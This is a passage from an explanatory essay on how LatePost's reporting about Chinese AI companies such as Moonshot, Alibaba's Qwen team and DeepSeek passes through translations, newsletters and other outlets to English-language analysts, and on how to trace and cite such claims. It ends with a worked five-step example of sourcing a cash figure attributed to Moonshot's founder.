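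Most other accounts from that week trace back to HF Capital, a financial adviser to some of the investors. Bloomberg's story, carried by The Edge Singapore, relied on a statement from the firm. TechCrunch relied on a social media post by an advisory firm involved in the deal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation* (2026). Song's *Moonshot AI raises $2 billion at valuation above $20 billion*, published by the Chinese news site Jiemian, cited "China Peakedness", apparently a literal translation of HF Capital's Chinese name.

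In July, Gordon (2026) gave the same two figures in the *Fortune* article *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. He didn't name a source for them, but his next sentence attributed Moonshot's annual recurring revenue of more than $200 million to a statement by "the company's financial advisor". HF Capital's statement in May had contained the same revenue figure, so *Fortune*'s information was almost certainly not independent. Gordon's wording also implied that the adviser worked for Moonshot, whereas Bloomberg had described HF Capital as working for some of the investors.

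This doesn't mean that *Fortune* copied LatePost. If LatePost's sources were close to the same adviser, both outlets got the figures from one place, and their agreement doesn't help confirm the figures. HF Capital was in a position to know them, but a firm that makes its money from deals also benefits when people hear about a big one.

Bloomberg found better evidence. A representative of Meituan's venture arm confirmed that it had taken part in the round, but did not confirm the total or the valuation. In June, Bloomberg's *China's Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) cited people familiar with Moonshot's next round, who said that the Meituan-led round valued the company at $20 billion and was still about to close. The size and valuation were therefore probably about right in May, but the claim that Moonshot had already raised the money was premature. *Fortune*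 still dated the round to May.

Moonshot didn't comment. It has been preparing to list in Hong Kong, where a prospectus normally has to disclose what earlier investors paid and when, so a listing should settle the amount and the date.

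## How analysts outside China use LatePost

Many people outside China who quote LatePost have only read it in English, through a translation, a newsletter or another outlet's report. These versions usually keep names and figures but often omit the date and occasion of a claim and any doubts about it, which readers need to judge it.

### From WeChat to a footnote

Analysts usually start with a Chinese article on WeChat, where they can see who published it and when, what the interviewer asked, and whether the reporter wrote "has raised" or "is close to raising". Translators work from the same pages. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese. Most of the Chinese articles he linked directly to on 11 May 2026 were on WeChat.

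Many translations are partial. *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), from the American newsletter ChinaTalk, covers a January summit in Beijing where Tang Jie of Zhipu and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot spoke. ChinaTalk's editors cut a 40-page Chinese transcript by half and reduced Yang's technical talk to a short summary. They announced the cut and put their own notes in brackets, but someone who quotes the English text still can't tell how a speaker qualified a remark in the missing half.

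Translations can also differ in wording. In ChinaTalk's version, Tang says the gap between Chinese and American models "might still be widening". In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Tang says it "may not have narrowed". An analyst who wants to know whether China is catching up could draw quite different conclusions from these. Both translations could be accurate, because in ChinaTalk's longer text Tang goes on to say that the gap hasn't narrowed as people imagined, and Geopolitechs may have quoted that sentence.

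A newsletter summary is even shorter and can easily omit the name of the original outlet. In issue 328 of ChinAI, Ding repeated a quotation about American and Chinese AI spending from a Chinese article. The article had taken it from "a media outlet", which readers can't identify from the summary.

Tony Peng, who writes the newsletter Recode China AI, uses an AI agent to compile and draft most of a weekly digest, then checks and edits it. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026), the edition published in October, drew on 132 stories, 68 of them in Chinese. It attributes one description of DeepSeek's funding round to "Chinese outlets", but the only Chinese outlet among the links is 36Kr.

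Policy researchers then cite the newsletters. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief on China's open-weight models, cites a Recode China AI post about a model from Kai-Fu Lee's company in a footnote. That post isn't known to draw on LatePost, but a LatePost claim could reach a policymaker the same way, with a footnote that cites only Peng's newsletter.

Old interviews can also look new. In January 2025, when DeepSeek had just become famous, Peng's Recode China AI published a translation of Liang Wenfeng's first interview, which was 20 months old. The subtitle gives the original month but not the outlet. ChinaTalk translated a Liang interview in November 2024, and its *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) credits the interview to 36Kr, the parent of Waves, which is enough for a reader to find it. The Wire China's *Who is Moonshot AI* (2025) is less helpful because it quotes Yang on training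 data but identifies the source only as "an interview this summer".

### Four LatePost stories in English

Many LatePost stories reach English-language readers without going through a translation or a newsletter. Reporters who read Chinese take the main facts directly from LatePost, and other English-language outlets copy from their reports.

On 31 December 2025, LatePost reported that Moonshot had raised $500 million, including $150 million from the lead investor, IDG Capital. It also cited a letter Yang sent to staff that day, which said that Moonshot held more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash and was in no rush to go public. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, credited LatePost for these details in a story that the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026). The Post also disclosed that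 it is owned by Alibaba, one of the investors in the round.

A day after LatePost's report, SiliconANGLE (2026) retold the South China Morning Post's story and described the letter as "seen by the SCMP". The SCMP may have obtained its own copy, but it had attributed the letter to LatePost. It had also written that the cash "helped explain" why Moonshot hadn't listed its shares, whereas SiliconANGLE called the cash "the reason why". Readers of SiliconANGLE's article could easily think Yang had given staff that reason.

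In *Moonshot AI lines up new funding at USD 4.8 billion valuation*, KrASIA reporter Lin credited LatePost for information about the investors in the December round and CNBC for news of the next round.

TechNode's *Kimi reportedly nears $2 billion funding round at over $20 billion valuation* (2026) also brought LatePost's May 2026 report on Moonshot's round to English readers, crediting LatePost by name. It linked to the Chinese article and kept the hedge that Moonshot was "close to completing" the round. This was more accurate than Song's statement that Moonshot had already raised the money, since the round was still open in June.

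The number of Moonshot's funding rounds is less certain. TechNode counted three completed rounds in January and February, before the $2 billion one, but Bloomberg described the round that Moonshot began seeking in June as its third in six months. One outlet may have counted several instalments as a single round, so the amounts are safer to cite than the count.

LatePost's story on Alibaba's Qwen team is easier to check because Geopolitechs translated much of it. CnTechPost's account of the plan to split the team matches that translation. But CnTechPost's headline mentioned Lin Junyang's resignation and the restructuring together, which suggests a link that LatePost had only called probable.

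Analysts outside China also use LatePost's reporting on carmakers. *The Harder Half* (2026), from the English-language newsletter China AI Dispatch, cites LatePost on BYD's plan to put its own driving chip, the Xuanji A3, in a production Denza car in 2027. The item first says that BYD "is bringing" the chip in-house, and only the next sentence makes clear that this is a plan LatePost reported.

The technical claims also need care. The newsletter rates one chip at over 700 trillion operations a second and three at over 2,100 trillion, just three times as much. A car may not get the full benefit of three chips, because they have to share work and data. The chip is also said to support Level 4 driving, in which a car needs no human driver within a defined area. That describes the chip's intended capability and doesn't mean BYD will sell a Level 4 car in 2027. The newsletter then quotes BYD's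 chairman, Wang Chuanfu, on the importance of chips without saying where he said it, so it would be a mistake to credit the quotation to LatePost.

### What translators choose

Ding told McKinsey in a podcast interview that he translated writing he "really enjoyed reading that week". He now sometimes lets readers choose what he translates. For issue 365 of ChinAI, he previewed ten recent articles, and readers voted for the one he would translate the following week. Paying subscribers' votes count for more.

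None of the ten articles came from LatePost. The sample is tiny, but the method probably favours other kinds of writing. Voters see only a title and a few sentences, which suits articles with a surprising general argument. A scoop about a resignation is old news by the time the votes are counted and the article is translated. Ding's choices can also affect what others translate, since at least one other translator has worked from his lists.

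Ding gives readers some protection against unreliable reporting. He names the outlet in each preview and describes it in a line, and he admitted he hadn't read one of the accounts closely. In another preview, he warned that some outlets had wrongly reported that DeepSeek and Zhipu trained their latest models entirely on Chinese chips.

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs Scout, which summarises Chinese technology news in English. ETO's *AI mystics and manufacturers* (2025) lists 18 editors' picks, most of which name an outlet. Seven are from the electronics site EEFocus and none are from LatePost. ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026) used 36Kr for news of Moonshot's fundraising in March 2026. An analyst who follows Moonshot through Scout could therefore miss LatePost's reporting on it.

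Speed matters more to other newsletters. China AI Dispatch's *88 Days* scans more than 100 Chinese sources a day for stories that haven't yet reached the English-language press. This is a good way to find LatePost's exclusives, but it leaves little time to check them.

People abroad probably get a lopsided view of LatePost. They see many of its scoops about money and departures, which news outlets want quickly, and fewer of its long interviews, which take days to translate. They may also conclude that Chinese AI companies mostly raise money and lose staff.

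### Whether to rely on it

One reason to rely on LatePost is that analysts outside China have few other sources on Chinese AI labs. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* says that Western observers usually learn about the labs from technical papers, the news and posts on X. Technical papers rarely cover impending resignations or which managers are losing part of their teams. LatePost's reporters found out about Alibaba's plan to split the Qwen team, and they had Yang's letter on the day he dated it. Reporters who have followed the same companies for years can also tell an unusual reorganisation from a routine one. Huang Junjie, the chief editor, told Telum Media that the internet giants "reflect the contradictions in our society", which suggests that he isn't only interested in what matters to investors.

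But quick access can also mean that someone wanted the story out. When Yang wrote his letter, Zhipu and MiniMax were about to list in Hong Kong. The news that Moonshot had plenty of cash and no need to hurry would reassure its staff and anyone thinking of joining or investing. The figure may still be accurate, but the fact that LatePost got the letter doesn't show that its reporters found something Moonshot wanted to hide.

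LatePost's detail isn't always exclusive. ETO's early 2025 list includes a 36Kr article on how DeepSeek hired new graduates for core technical jobs and took no venture capital. The article appeared more than a year before LatePost's feature on the company.

Regulation is another reason for caution. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* points out that the labs depend on the Cyberspace Administration of China for permits to run their models in the country. Founders therefore have a strong reason not to criticise it in public, and Chinese law also gives editors reasons to avoid the subject. An analyst abroad can conclude almost nothing when a founder doesn't complain about censorship in a LatePost interview. Reporters who hope for another interview may also soften a story. Few of LatePost's articles are available in full in English, so a mistranslation can circulate for a long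 time before anyone notices.

LatePost has published stories that companies disliked, which is the best reply to the concern that it depends on their goodwill. ByteDance's managers disputed a pay figure it reported, and Alibaba's presumably disliked its report that some executives considered Qwen 3.5 half-finished. Reporters who depended entirely on goodwill would probably have left both out. Analysts who ignored LatePost would also have to rely more on company announcements, which are even more selective.

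Some evidence doesn't come through journalists. Epoch AI collected more than 1,600 job postings from six Chinese AI companies and found that the labs still relied on Nvidia chips but were exploring domestic ones. Companies have good reason to describe jobs accurately because they need applicants with the right skills. But job postings are slow and incomplete, and they don't show the size of a funding round.

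LatePost is worth relying on for events and organisational changes, especially when a filing or another newsroom may later confirm them. It is much weaker evidence of people's motives, since its sources may be guessing or have taken a side.

### How to cite a LatePost claim

Suppose an analyst reads in SiliconANGLE's article that Moonshot has more than 10 billion yuan in cash and wants to use the figure.

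1. **Find the first publisher.** SiliconANGLE's writer took the figure from the South China Morning Post, whose reporters credited LatePost. The analyst should look for LatePost's article and, if it can't be found, cite the newspaper as relaying it.
2. **Identify the evidence.** LatePost was citing a letter from Yang to his staff. The figure is therefore a founder's own statement, and neither an audited account nor the word of an unnamed source.
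3. **Restore the date and the hedges.** Yang dated the letter 31 December 2025. Moonshot has raised billions of dollars since, so "has" should become "had". Yang also ruled out a hurry to list only "in the short term".
4. **Look for an independent check.** KrASIA's article doesn't count, because Lin relied on LatePost too. Some arithmetic helps a little. If the $1.4 billion included the new $500 million, Moonshot had about $900 million before the round. It had raised about $1.3 billion in 2024, so it would have needed to keep the equivalent of about 70% of that money. This is possible for a company that also had revenue and earlier funding, but it is high enough to be worth checking against a prospectus.
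5. **Name the whole chain.** The analyst could write: "According to the South China Morning Post, LatePost reported on 31 December 2025 that Moonshot's founder had told staff the company held more than 10 billion yuan in cash."
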